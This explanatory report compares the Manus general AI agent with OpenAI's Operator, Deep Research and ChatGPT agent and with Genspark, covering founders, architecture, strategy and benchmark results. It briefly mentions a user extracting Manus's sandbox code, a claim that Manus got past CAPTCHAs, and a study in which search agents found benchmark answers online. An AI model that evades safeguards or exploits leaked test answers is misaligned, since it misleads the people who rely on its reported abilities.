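# Xiao Hong and Manus against OpenAI Operator, Deep Research and Genspark

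## What were Manus and its main rivals in 2025?

Manus is a general AI agent, a product that takes a goal in plain language and carries out many kinds of multi-step tasks with little supervision. Butterfly Effect, the company of Chinese entrepreneur Xiao Hong, launched it on 6 March 2025. OpenAI had already released two agents that year, Operator and Deep Research. Genspark, another start-up with Chinese founders, released its Super Agent within a month of the Manus launch. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but China later blocked the sale, and Manus has been independent again since 1 September 2026.

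### Xiao Hong and his co-founders

Xiao, also known as Red, studied software engineering at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, where he began making tools for the Chinese messaging app WeChat. According to ChinaTalk's *Manus*, he founded Nightingale Technology in 2015 and built Yiban, which helps people manage WeChat accounts, and then Weiban, a similar assistant for the corporate version of WeChat. Weiban benefited when its rival WeTool disappeared in 2020. Minglue Technology eventually bought Weiban, and in 2022 Xiao left Minglue to make Monica, a browser extension he pitched as "ChatGPT for Google" and sold mainly outside China.

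Monica explains much about Manus. Monica had no large model of its own, and in the first half of 2023 it added all the major ones because users asked for them. People in the industry call such a product a wrapper, often dismissively, but Xiao seems not to have minded. He pointed investors to Poe, a fast-growing app that was also a shell around other companies' models, and told them that "if you can perfect the shell, that's still a big deal". He also said that he would not consider working on big models without enough business to support them. Butterfly Effect is an application company, which builds products on other companies' models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are model companies, which train their own.

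Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, left high school at 17 to write a web browser and later founded Peak Labs, which made a search engine called Magi. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) recalled that he had trained language models from scratch at his last start-up and that GPT-3 made them irrelevant overnight. The third co-founder, Zhang Tao, runs product and had spent more than eleven years working on consumer software. Zhang said in a talk recorded in Data Phoenix's *Manus AI for everybody* that the team had built an AI browser before Manus and given it up.

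### One task, from request to finished file

One of the company's launch demonstrations, screening résumés, shows how an agent differs from a chatbot. The user uploads a batch of résumés and asks for the best candidates. A chatbot would answer in one go from whatever text fits in its context window, while Manus starts a job that may take dozens of minutes.

The request goes first to a planner, a model whose only job is to break the goal into smaller steps, which executor agents then carry out. Tizkova described this division in *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers*, written for E2B, the firm that supplies the virtual computers. Each task gets its own sandbox, an isolated cloud computer where the agent can browse, run code and store files. Zhang's team first tried Docker, a common way of packaging software, but it took 10 to 20 seconds to start and lacked the full functions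 of an operating system. An E2B machine starts in about 150 milliseconds. The isolation also limits damage. Manus told its users in January 2026 that the agent can format the sandbox's whole disk without affecting any other task or the user's account.

Manus works in a loop inside the sandbox. The model reads the record of the task so far and picks one action, such as opening a file or running a command. The sandbox carries it out and adds the result to the record. An average task takes around 50 such actions, by Ji's count, which is enough for a model to lose track of the plan. So Manus writes a to-do list in a file and keeps rewriting it, ticking off finished items. Rewriting the list puts the plan back at the end of the model's context (the text it works from at each step), where the model attends to it most.

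The agent reads the résumés page by page and notes what matters about each applicant. Long documents would soon fill the context, so Manus can drop a document's text and keep only its location on the disk, which lets it reopen the document later. Screening résumés takes little browsing, but another launch demonstration, a search for a New York property, sent the agent through American real-estate websites. When code is quicker than clicking, the agent can write a short program, run it in the sandbox and save the output. At the end, the user gets a ranking, a profile of each candidate and the ranking criteria, and can ask for all of it as a spreadsheet, according to King of Computer Media's *Chinese startup launches “Manus”* (2025).

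Ji used résumé review as an example of how the agent fails. Given a batch of 20, he wrote, it often falls into a rhythm and repeats an action because its record is full of similar ones, and then it overgeneralises or makes things up. His team varied the wording and format of the record slightly to give the model less of a pattern to copy. The fix is clever, but a recruiter would still want to check the agent's work on the later résumés.

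### The models under Manus

At launch the company said only that Manus ran on several models. Within days, a user on X got Manus to hand over the code that runs its sandbox and found signs of Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, along with 29 tools and an open-source program called Browser Use. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) reported on 10 March that Ji had broadly confirmed these findings. He named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open models, which his team had fine-tuned (trained further for its own purposes). The team was also testing the newer Claude 3.7. Rai, Zhu and Chan (2025) reported the same confirmation for Bloomberg in *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead*.

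In July, Zhang gave a different list. He told an audience in Silicon Valley that Manus used only Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini, according to the machine-generated transcript in Data Phoenix's *Manus vs OpenAI*. He was explaining why the product was not available in China, so he may have meant only the American suppliers. It isn't clear whether Manus had stopped using Qwen.

Butterfly Effect itself built mostly the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. Ji's team rebuilt it four times. Much of its design follows from Anthropic's prices. An agent rereads its whole record before every short action, so Manus fed its models about 100 tokens (word fragments) for each one they produced. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet, but only $0.30 for text its servers had already processed and stored. The discount applies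 only where the new input starts exactly as the old one did, so including the current time at the top of the instructions can lose it. Manus therefore adds only to the end of the record. It also keeps the list of tools unchanged throughout a task, blocking those unsuitable for a given step instead of deleting them.

### The rivals

OpenAI and Genspark had the same general aim and went about it differently. The main launches fell within six months.

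| Date in 2025 | Product | Company | Models underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Operator | OpenAI | Computer-Using Agent, with GPT-4o's vision |
| 2 February | Deep Research | OpenAI | A version of o3 |
| 6 March | Manus | Butterfly Effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fine-tuned Qwen |
| 2 April | Super Agent | Genspark | Nine models, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's |
| 17 July | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | A new model in the o3 family |

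Operator is a computer-use agent, which means it operates a computer through the screen, as a person does. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes how the model receives a screenshot, reasons in words about what to do next, and then clicks, scrolls or types, after which a new screenshot shows the result. Because it needs only screenshots, it can in principle use any website made for people, including those without an API. OpenAI released Operator as a research preview to US subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan. Operator hands the browser back to the user for passwords, payments and CAPTCHAs.

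Operator would have been a poor choice for the résumés because OpenAI had trained it to refuse high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) gives a decision on a job application as an example. Operator was also weak at complex interfaces such as slideshow editors.

Deep Research read web pages, while Operator clicked through them to carry out tasks. The user asked Deep Research a question, waited between 5 and 30 minutes, and got a long report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) attributes its skill to reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI trained a version of its o3 model on hard research problems that required a browser and the programming language Python. The model learned to plan a search, follow leads and turn back when they went nowhere. It could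 also analyse uploaded files and draw charts from them, but it could not fill in forms or get past a login.

The sharpest contrast with Manus is in how Deep Research was trained. Both products run a model in a loop with tools, but OpenAI trained the whole loop end to end, while Butterfly Effect used other companies' models and focused on building the system around them. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, one of the leads of Deep Research argued that optimising directly for the outcome gives much better results than trying to "glue together models" that nobody had trained for the job. An application company can do little of this training with Claude, because it does not have the model's weights, but it can do some with an open model such as Qwen.

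Genspark combined models from several companies and made that its selling point. Former executives of the Chinese search company Baidu founded it in 2023, and it ran an AI search engine before turning to agents. Genspark (2025) presented Super Agent as a "Mixture-of-Agents" with tools and datasets built in-house. It launched with nine language models, more than 80 tools and over ten datasets. According to Genspark's chief technology officer, Kay Zhu, the system sends creative writing and deep research to OpenAI's models, complex reasoning and code to Claude, and images and video to Gemini. Other models grade finished sessions and each step's contribution to the result, and the system uses those grades to choose tools better next time. By November it had more than 30 models and 150 tools, according to Amazon's *Genspark joins forces with AWS* (2025).

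Zhu (2025), in *Less Control, More Tools*, also disagreed with "purists" who would give an agent only a computer, a keyboard and a mouse. He argued that an engineer whose laptop already has the right programs will finish before an equally good engineer with a blank machine. The comparison is reasonable, but it leaves out the work of building and maintaining those programs. Some of Genspark's tools can do things a browser can't. "Call For Me" telephones a restaurant or a dentist and holds the conversation, with one OpenAI model speaking while a second monitors and steers it. Genspark also demonstrated its own version of the résumé task live in June, when Super Agent collected job applicants from a Gmail inbox, saved their résumés and drafted replies.

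OpenAI built ChatGPT agent after finding that many Operator users were asking it for research, or for research followed by action, such as investigating a trip and then booking it. Because Operator was bad at long articles and Deep Research at interactive pages, the company joined the two teams. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a text browser for fast reading, a visual browser for clicking, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Gmail, all on one virtual computer. The terminal can therefore edit files downloaded in the browser. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, the developers said they gave the model the tools and hard tasks, rewarded it for correct and efficient work, and let it learn for itself when to use each tool. When asked to find a restaurant, it typically reads reviews as text, then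 switches to the visual browser to see photographs of the food and check for free tables.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent looked the most like Manus of all its rivals. It had its own computer, browser, command line and files, and it produced slides and spreadsheets as well as text. OpenAI closed the standalone Operator site soon after launching it.

Many other companies offered agents. Anthropic had shown Computer Use, in which Claude operates a screen, in October 2024, and the programmer Simon Willison immediately noticed how closely Operator's interface resembled it (*Introducing Operator*). Google had a browser agent called Mariner. Devin, from the American company Cognition, specialised in software engineering. In July 2025, The Information listed several more agents from Chinese founders: Flowith and Fellou, which both presented themselves as Californian, and Lovart, a San Francisco company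 whose agent does design work. Skywork was another general agent of Chinese origin. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also wanted other developers to build on its technology, and on 11 June its cloud business released a new model, Doubao 1.6, with 12 tools for making and running agents, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2025).

### Suppliers that were also competitors

Anthropic sold Claude to Butterfly Effect while offering Computer Use under its own name. Google was in the same position with Gemini and Mariner. OpenAI both supplied Genspark and competed with it. On 1 July 2025 OpenAI (2025) published an admiring customer story about Genspark, which used GPT-4.1 for research, another OpenAI model for images and a third for telephone calls. Sixteen days later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which makes slides and spreadsheets for much the same users. Zhu continued to describe Genspark as a strategic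 partner of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

None of this was secret, or very unusual for a cloud business. OpenAI even planned to sell developers access to the model inside Operator so they could build their own computer-use agents. But suppliers set the terms, and Anthropic and Google do not let customers offer their models in certain countries, including China. Zhang gave this as the reason Manus did not serve the Chinese market and as one reason the company moved to Singapore.

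## How did Xiao Hong and his team say Manus was different?

Xiao did not see reliance on other companies' models as a weakness. He explained why, and predicted competition with the giants, in a three-hour interview with the podcaster Zhang Xiaojun in February 2025, which Tencent's news portal published the week Manus launched. His co-founders made their cases later, when that competition had begun. On 18 July, the day after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, Zhang Tao spoke on stage and Ji Yichao published a long technical post. Ji also gave Zhang Xiaojun an interview in December, shortly before the sale to Meta.

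### Xiao's bet on stronger models

Xiao called his main idea the "new Andy-Bill law". The old law came from the personal computer industry, where Andy Grove's Intel kept making faster chips and Bill Gates's Microsoft kept using up the speed with more powerful operating systems. In Xiao's version, model companies supply stronger reasoning, and application companies turn it into something users notice, such as an agent that plans a job and writes code for it. This account comes from *Xiao Hong (Red)* (立委, 2025), an openly admiring listener's summary, so some of the phrasing may not be Xiao's.

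The analogy is imperfect because Intel did not sell a rival to Windows, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered their own agents. A model company can sell its new reasoning abilities to application companies and still be the first to use them. Xiao advised against setting the two kinds of company against each other, but whether they competed also depended on the model companies.

He also half-jokingly advised founders to guess what models will be able to do next, build a product around it, and wait for the model to arrive. Zhang reasoned similarly in July, when an audience member asked about building an Android app with Manus. He replied that current models could not handle such a large code base, but better ones might in six months or so, and Manus's simple design would let it benefit. Every other customer of the improved model can benefit too, so waiting helps only a company that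 has already built something its rivals have not.

Ji's account of how Manus began suggests that the team had found such an opening. According to zhuanfeng's *What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?* (2026), a listener's notes on the December interview, the idea came from watching people who weren't engineers use Cursor, an AI code editor. They talked to the AI and let it write code to solve problems unrelated to software. Manus hid the code and ran the job in the cloud. Using the cloud also avoided two problems with the AI browser the team had abandoned: the AI and the user got in each other's way, and the user's computer had to stay awake during long tasks.

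Xiao's view of rivals was more combative. He thought founders should reason about competitors as players in a game and not extrapolate from their resources. Baidu had the best algorithm engineers, he said, so extrapolation would have predicted that it would win at recommending content, yet ByteDance did far better. A new player can change the rules for everyone. Xiao urged founders to make themselves "an important variable in the game", a line that Buteau's *Lessons from Xiao Hong of Manus AI* credits to the podcast's page.

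ByteDance and DeepSeek show that a giant's resources do not decide the outcome, but they are the newcomers people remember, and their success does not help predict which start-up will join them. Xiao seems to have made a weaker claim. He expected ByteDance and other giants to catch up quickly in agents but thought there would still be room for people who loved making applications. Fortune (2025) reported that he told Tencent he meant to compete globally, not just in China.

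His earlier defence of wrappers, in a January 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, rested on similar reasoning. He wanted more business before he would consider training large models, and he expected China's cloud companies to offer customised versions, so his own company would not need to. In another translated extract, he said that private data from the Monica browser extension, which a bare model lacks, would help set the company apart from competitors. That is a more conventional advantage than anything Zhang claimed in July 2025, but privacy concerns could easily undermine it, because the extension asked for permission to log keystrokes.

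Some of what Xiao said distinguished Manus only from chatbots. According to Feng's *Chinese AI agent Manus transcends chatbots, founder of start-up Butterfly Effect says*, Xiao argued that an agent is "more like a human being" because it acts on its environment, collects feedback and uses it as the next prompt. Operator also did these things.

### Zhang's answer to ChatGPT agent

Chappy Asel of The AI Collective, a community group, interviewed Zhang before an audience in Silicon Valley that had just watched Manus compared with another agent. Zhang had to explain how the two differed. The Data Phoenix transcript is machine-made and has "Mandus" for "Manus" at one point, so his exact words are uncertain.

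He began by saying the team was happy that a big lab had built the same thing as Manus, which he took as proof that the company had chosen the right direction. Investors and journalists had kept asking what Manus would do when that happened. The team had posted a friendly message welcoming OpenAI to the game.

When Asel asked what one thing made Manus best, Zhang pointed to a line he had put on the company's homepage, "less structure, more intelligence". Manus would be a hand for other companies' models rather than another brain. The team avoided predefined workflows and specialised instructions because he thought they kept a model from using its full ability. 01.me's *AI Agent, Destined to Explode?!* (2025) records a March panel that drew a similar distinction between "compiled" agents such as Dify, a tool for building AI workflows, and "interpreted" ones such as Manus. The panel compared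 general agents like Manus to geeky programmers who know when code will solve a problem.

The slogan distinguishes Manus from workflow software better than from ChatGPT agent, since it could also describe OpenAI's approach. Manus still has a planner, a to-do list and rules about which tools the model may use at each step, while OpenAI trained its model to decide when to use each tool.

Manus disagreed more clearly with Genspark, over how many tools to give an agent. Zhang said that giving current models more than about 30 or 40 tools made them perform significantly worse, and Ji warned in his post that a "heavily armed agent gets dumber". This was one reason Zhang was wary of MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools. He also could not vouch for tools that volunteers had written and described. Genspark had launched with more than 80 tools and kept adding to them. The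 two positions may be compatible if Genspark shows its models only a few tools at a time, but the companies were at least choosing to put their effort into different things.

Zhang next claimed that Manus was free to choose its models. Three years earlier, he said, an application company could use only OpenAI's. By 2025 several labs sold very good models, so Manus could pick the best one for each task at a reasonable price, without spending three to six months on fine-tuning. He weakened this claim by saying in the same conversation that Manus used only Anthropic's and Google's models. Having two suppliers was better than having one, but both also made agents.

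When a user who paid for both products asked when to choose Manus, Zhang said to use it when you want finished work, such as a detailed report or well-designed slides, and don't want to answer follow-up questions. He would assign a task, put his phone back in his pocket and expect a result five or ten minutes later. By his figures, most users didn't edit the slides Manus made. About 20% did, and 40% did in Japan. The team had also worked hard on letting users interrupt a running task, but found that very few did. That fits the idea of handing a job over, although an early mistake may go unnoticed until the end.

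ChatGPT agent also produced slides and spreadsheets, so the difference was in emphasis and quality. Judging the quality of the results requires outside tests.

### A general product for ordinary people

Asel put to Zhang the standard start-up advice to find a niche, own it and expand from there, which was the reverse of what Manus was doing. Zhang answered that he saw an opportunity in a general agent for ordinary people because almost nobody was building one. He said everyone he met on a visit to Silicon Valley in March was building vertical agents, which do one kind of work, such as sales or marketing.

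Zhang's example was the AI trip planner, which had turned up at every hackathon he judged. The technology worked and the demonstrations looked good, but most people travel once or twice a year and forget the product in between, so the company has to pay for advertising every time it wants them back. He thought a narrow product could succeed with businesses, because their staff need it often, but that consumers need something that covers many occasional tasks.

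The argument is sound up to a point, but people must remember that a general agent exists before they can use it. Zhang's user research also complicated the argument. Two months of interviews showed that people were often first amazed when they tried an unusual request that no existing tool could handle, and then had no reason to repeat it. The team therefore turned to knowledge workers and the tasks they do often, mainly research, documents and slides. In Brazil, by contrast, about 90% of users reached Manus by phone, and many were small business owners who wanted a web page to send to customers.

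By December Ji was talking about "prosumers", people who use consumer software for serious work and will pay for it. He and his colleagues did not want to build China's version of Cursor, according to AI Proem's *'Mens et Manus', the story of Manus*, an account of the same interview. Ji still defended general agents. He thought that a vertical agent was a general one with constraints added, and that a general agent could carry one piece of work across several fields. It might research a market, build a website with a database, analyse the visitors and draft the sales emails in a single session. This is a better argument for a broad product than the trip planner, because it depends on tasks building on each other and not just on how often people return.

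### Keeping the model replaceable

Ji's July post on Manus's blog gives the engineering argument. At the start of the project, the team could either train an open model end to end as an agent or build on frontier models' ability to follow instructions and examples in their context. Ji chose the second because at his last start-up, each round of training and evaluation could take weeks, even though the models were tiny. By changing only the model's context, Manus could ship an improvement in hours.

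Manus could also switch models. Ji wrote that if progress in models is a rising tide, Manus should be "the boat, not the pillar stuck to the seabed". The Deep Research team argued the opposite, in favor of end-to-end training. Such training can teach a model habits that instructions only approximate, but a company that has spent months on one model has a reason to keep it after a better one appears.

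Ji called the work context engineering, which means deciding what goes into the model's context at each step and in what form. He cared most about how often the agent got the supplier's discount on text already processed. The data the servers store for each token depends on everything before it, so even writing the same data fields in a different order can lose the discount. Reusing text also made the agent respond faster. The savings mattered because the company spent hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, as AI Proem reported from the December interview.

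For memory, Manus kept long material in files it could reopen. An agent cannot know which detail will matter ten steps later, so any summary that permanently discards information is risky. Although Ji didn't say so, ordinary files also suit the aim of changing models, since a new model can read them as easily as the old one.

The team also left failed actions in the record. Many developers hide errors and try again, but Ji found that the model was less likely to repeat a failed step when the step and its error message stayed in the record.

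All this made the model fairly replaceable, though switching would have taken some work. Some suppliers required developers to mark which text to store. Manus's way of blocking tools involved starting the model's reply for it, which most but not all suppliers allowed in some form. Adjusting for such differences is still much less work than retraining. The methods themselves soon changed, and by December Ji had described revisions to deal with "context rot", the decline in a model's performance as its context fills, and to coordinate several agents.

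### Could the big labs steamroll Manus?

The policy analyst Dean Ball thought Manus was better than Operator. But days after the launch, he said on a ChinaTalk podcast that if he were an investor he would worry about the big labs' next computer-use agents, which might "steamroll" Manus. He borrowed the word from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Ball argued that a lead over one version of Operator was little evidence of a lead over the next.

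Another guest, the writer Rohit Krishnan, agreed that labs had already driven some coding start-ups out of business, but he doubted that the labs cared enough about agents. They kept making models smarter and neglected obvious features: Claude could not search the web at the time, and OpenAI's o1 Pro could not accept documents. Researchers who had joined a lab to build human-level AI might leave if told to work on products. This described early 2025 well, but it became much less reassuring four months later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent.

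Zhang replied that the only moat a start-up can have, meaning a lasting defence against competitors, is to work very fast. He said the team had never thought of technical secrets as its moat and had explained its methods at user meetings within a week or so of the launch. Someone at a frontier lab had apparently put Manus six months ahead of other agents. Zhang thought the lead was three months, and he wanted to regain it each time the others caught up.

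He did not say how he measured this. Genspark had released Super Agent less than four weeks after Manus appeared, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent a little over four months after Manus. Launching earlier also does not mean having a better product. Speed is a believable advantage for a small team, but the team has to stay faster to keep it, and OpenAI could launch later without serious harm.

Ball's other explanation for why Manus looked better than Operator should have troubled the founders more. He said that Manus had no guardrails, and that OpenAI and Anthropic risked legal trouble, damage to their reputations and objections from their own staff if they released an agent like that. The résumé demonstration fits his explanation, since Manus advertised a kind of task that OpenAI had trained Operator to refuse. If caution was holding the labs back, part of Manus's lead came from a willingness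 to take risks, and a larger company could close that part by relaxing its rules, without any technical advance. Krishnan, who had found no public comment by Xiao on safety, was glad that somebody was trying. He saw booking train tickets as more of an engineering problem than a safety problem.

TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the sale to Meta fell through and the original founders are running Manus again. That makes it harder to answer the separate question of whether the sale proved Ball right.

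### Suppliers that can say no, and rivals with the same models

Shawn Wang, who runs the AI newsletter and podcast Latent Space, described a different danger on the same programme. OpenAI was choosing to release products instead of selling access to its newest model, o3, and he predicted that developers would never get it. He said that withholding models would stop "the Manuses of the world in their tracks". He was wrong about o3, which OpenAI began selling access to in April 2025. But a lab could still keep its best model for its own agent for a few months, and Zhang claimed a lead of only a few months.

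The team answered that it could change suppliers. That helps if one lab withholds a model or raises its prices, but it helps less if the few labs with the best models all favour their own agents or restrict where their customers can come from.

Wang was otherwise optimistic about application companies. He thought investors had almost reversed their view of wrappers and now saw the model as the commodity. He said Anthropic was selling Claude at cost, while a company with a good agent could charge based on the human work it replaced, perhaps thousands of dollars a month. Ji was less optimistic in December. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, and he compared the business to manufacturing, where costs rise with every unit made. Anthropic could also raise its prices later.

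Manus found it harder to set itself apart from other application companies, since any of them could buy the same models. Being free to choose its models did not distinguish it from Genspark, which if anything had more choice because it also used OpenAI's.

Ji answered by comparing Monica to sashimi, which is only as good as the fish, and Manus to a cooked seafood dish, which depends on both the ingredients and the cook. He called taste a moat, by which he meant knowing what to build, what to leave out and which benchmarks to pursue. He also said that building agents meant doing a thousand small things right. All of that could be true and still be hard for a customer or an investor to check in advance, because Genspark's engineers would surely say the same about their own product.

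Users' corrections might give the company an advantage that is harder to copy. In the December interview, Ji said that users teach the system by correcting it, and that judging subjective quality well could itself become a defence against competitors. He also expected the line between model and application companies to blur, with the leading applications developing some model capabilities of their own. Ten months earlier, Xiao had told Tencent that he had not considered building large language models "from day one".

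## How did outside tests judge Manus against its rivals?

The first scores for Manus came from its maker, Butterfly Effect, which claimed record results on the GAIA benchmark at launch. GAIA is a public set of questions that require browsing, files and tools and have short, checkable answers. Independent tests came later, and the main ones left out at least one important rival.

### The companies' own GAIA scores

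Steel.dev's *GAIA* reproduces a GAIA question that asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne patients, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. Answers get no partial credit. The questions have three levels of difficulty, and the hardest need long chains of steps.

Manus said on its launch page that it had tested the same configuration its customers would use and had taken its rivals' scores from OpenAI's blog. Its chart reproduces those scores correctly, rounding OpenAI's figures of 74.29%, 69.06% and 47.6% for Deep Research. Both companies reported pass@1, the score when an agent gets one attempt at each question.

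| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 86.5% | 70.1% | 57.7% | about 73.4% |
| Deep Research | 74.3% | 69.1% | 47.6% | 67.4% |
| Questions in the validation set | 53 | 86 | 26 | 165 |
| Manus's lead, in questions | 6.5 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 10 |

GAIA's validation set, the part with published answers, has 53 questions on Level 1, 86 on Level 2 and 26 on Level 3, according to *Agent KB* (2025), a paper on how agents can reuse experience. OpenAI almost certainly used this set, because its overall average exactly matches the average of its three scores weighted by those numbers. Manus probably did too. Its percentages match 45 correct answers out of 52 on Level 1, 61 out of 87 on Level 2 and 15 out of 26 on Level 3. That is the same total of 165 questions, with one moved from Level 1 to Level 2.

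Manus therefore led by six or seven questions on Level 1 and by two or three on Level 3. On Level 2, which has more than half of the questions, the two agents were less than one question apart. Techpoint Africa wrote that Manus made "similar gains on harder levels", which is roughly true of Level 3 but wrong for Level 2. Fortune was more careful and reported a claim that Manus was better "on some fronts".

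Manus left out a second set of scores that OpenAI had published. When Deep Research tried each question 64 times and gave its most consistent answer, it scored 78.66%, 73.21% and 58.03% on Levels 1, 2 and 3. Those scores beat Manus's single attempts on Level 2 and, very slightly, on Level 3. Manus was right to compare single attempts, since hardly any customer would pay for 64. Still, the higher scores suggest that Deep Research could often find an answer it had missed on a particular run.

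Genspark then claimed to have beaten Manus. VentureBeat reported Genspark's score as 87.8% against 86% for Manus, without naming a level. The 87.8% appears to cover Level 1 only. Dupple's *How Leni beat Genspark and Manus on the GAIA benchmark in 2026*, a promotional article for another agent, gives Genspark's scores as 87.8, 72.7 and 58.8% on Levels 1, 2 and 3. On those figures, Genspark led Manus by about two questions on Level 2 and by less than one on each of the other levels.

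Other comparisons used the wrong scores. In *Manus AI just got Genspark’d*, DataChaz compared Genspark's 87.8% and Manus's 86.5% with 67.9% for Deep Research, but 67.9% was the Level 1 score of the best agent before Deep Research. Steel.dev's ranking lists Manus's Level 1 score in a column of averages, 14 points above Deep Research's 64-attempt result. Using Manus's average instead reduces the gap to less than one point.

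### What a company can show by testing itself

Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* explains that GAIA has a second, larger set of questions whose answers are private. Scores on the public set are easier to inflate, even by accident. OpenAI found that the answers had leaked widely online, so it blocked several websites during its test. Manus's launch page mentions no such precaution, although the company may have taken one.

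An agent that searches the web can find a test's answers by accident. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for this on six benchmarks, mostly medical, and estimated that it raised scores by up to 4%. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled medical questions. The study did not cover GAIA or Manus, but a 4-point error on GAIA's validation set would equal six or seven questions, far more than the gap between Genspark and Manus.

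The agent maker Trase scored 70.3% on the public questions and nearly 67% on the private ones, which is limited evidence of how scores differ between the two sets. The figures come from *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again*, an announcement by Trase's investor Red Cell Partners.

Leni, the AI business analyst that Dupple was promoting, shows another way a self-run score can go wrong. Its makers first reported 77.6% on the validation set, which put it in first place, ahead of Genspark's 75.4%. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) corrected the company's own figure to 75.2%, just behind Genspark, because the original had mixed single attempts with the best of several. The paper also acknowledged that the differences between Leni and its rivals were within the margin of error. For a score near 75% on 165 questions, that margin is almost seven points either way, so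 even Manus's six-point overall lead over Deep Research could be partly due to luck.

Researchers at Princeton ran the GAIA benchmark independently. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 23 evaluations with two scaffolds. The best result on the project's *GAIA Benchmark* page is 64.85%, for Claude Opus 4. The page does not list Manus, Genspark or OpenAI's Deep Research, so it cannot confirm or refute their scores.

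The Princeton results bear on the Manus team's broader claim that the software around a model, or scaffold, matters a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a high reasoning setting, scored 64.24% in Princeton's own scaffold but only 35.76% in Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, an open-source attempt to reproduce OpenAI's product. The two runs cost about the same. In the better scaffold, Claude answered 15 of the 26 Level 3 questions correctly, the same share that Manus reported, but it did much worse than Manus on the easy ones.

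Manus reported internal tests instead of new GAIA scores with versions 1.5, 1.6 and 2.0, according to Future AGI, which sells AI evaluation tools. GAIA was also becoming too easy to separate the best agents. By April 2026 the leaders had reached 92.36%, using combinations of models from several companies.

### Trying the agents by hand

In the best-known hands-on test from March 2025, Manus booked a train ticket on Amtrak's website at its first attempt, while Operator failed consistently. Dean Ball, who ran the test, told ChinaTalk it was his favourite for computer-use agents. He had no invitation code and used someone else's account briefly, so he tried Manus on only this task and had one successful run. The result is good evidence that Manus could do something Operator struggled with, but we can infer very little from it about how often Manus would succeed.

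On the same programme, Shawn Wang described a broader set of trials in which members of the Latent Space community had run Manus and Operator side by side. He said that Manus "consistently came out on top", but he was reporting the results secondhand and did not say how many tasks the members had tried or how they had judged them. He was also somewhat suspicious of the launch because the company had given codes to influencers, so many of the first public verdicts came from people it had chosen.

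Neither Ball nor Rohit Krishnan treated these results as proof that Manus was a better everyday product. Ball did not expect to use Manus daily, partly for security reasons, and found Deep Research and coding tools such as Cursor more useful. Krishnan rated Manus about level with Operator, "arguably better, perhaps slightly worse".

The booking test is a poor way to check Ball's suspicion that a lack of guardrails helped Manus. Operator leaves payments and CAPTCHAs to the user, so it was not designed to complete a purchase alone, and Ball did not say at which step it failed. Techpoint Africa credited Manus with getting past CAPTCHAs. If it did, that part of the difference came from OpenAI's restrictions on Operator rather than the ability of its model.

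OpenAI took other precautions with Deep Research. The *deep research system card* describes training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker puts new instructions for the agent in the text of a web page. OpenAI also added controls to stop the agent from leaking private data if such an attack succeeded. These measures probably matter little on GAIA, which mostly tests finding facts, so weaker guardrails explain the train ticket better than they explain the benchmark scores. Running one agent with its safeguards on and then off would show how much they reduce its performance.

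Genspark's Super Agent was easier for outsiders to try. VentureBeat found that it opened in a browser without personal credentials, while Manus still had a waiting list. A writer for the newsletter Why Try AI used Super Agent for several real tasks over a week and called it the first general agent to impress him, but this was one person's experience and he did not systematically compare it with Manus.

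Credible comparisons are scarcer after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Wombatech's *chat gpt、 manus、genspark and skywork* reproduces a comparison run by Skywork, itself a competitor. One task was to order bakery goods and cheese from the grocer Whole Foods for a family party. Genspark took 53 seconds, Manus 9 minutes, Skywork 9 minutes 21 seconds and ChatGPT agent 25 minutes. Skywork recorded that the other three agents "offered guidance" and that its own did not. It recorded no completed order for any of the four, so the times do not show how quickly they could do what the user asked.

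### The Remote Labor Index

The strongest evidence in Manus's favour came in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested six agents on 240 freelance projects. The index was a joint effort by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. (One of its senior authors, Alexandr Wang, also had ties to Meta.)

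The projects were real work, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. Each had a written brief, the necessary files and a finished version by a professional. Their fields included architecture, video, product design, games and data analysis. The professionals had spent a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours per project, and the set was worth $143,991. The researchers kept 230 of the projects private, and none of the project descriptions could be found by searching, which avoids much of GAIA's problem with leaked answers.

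Each agent received the brief, the files and a list of formats that the evaluators could open. Three human evaluators then compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of the evaluators passed.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed | Elo | Value of passed projects |
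|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | 468 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | 441 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | 454 | $520 |
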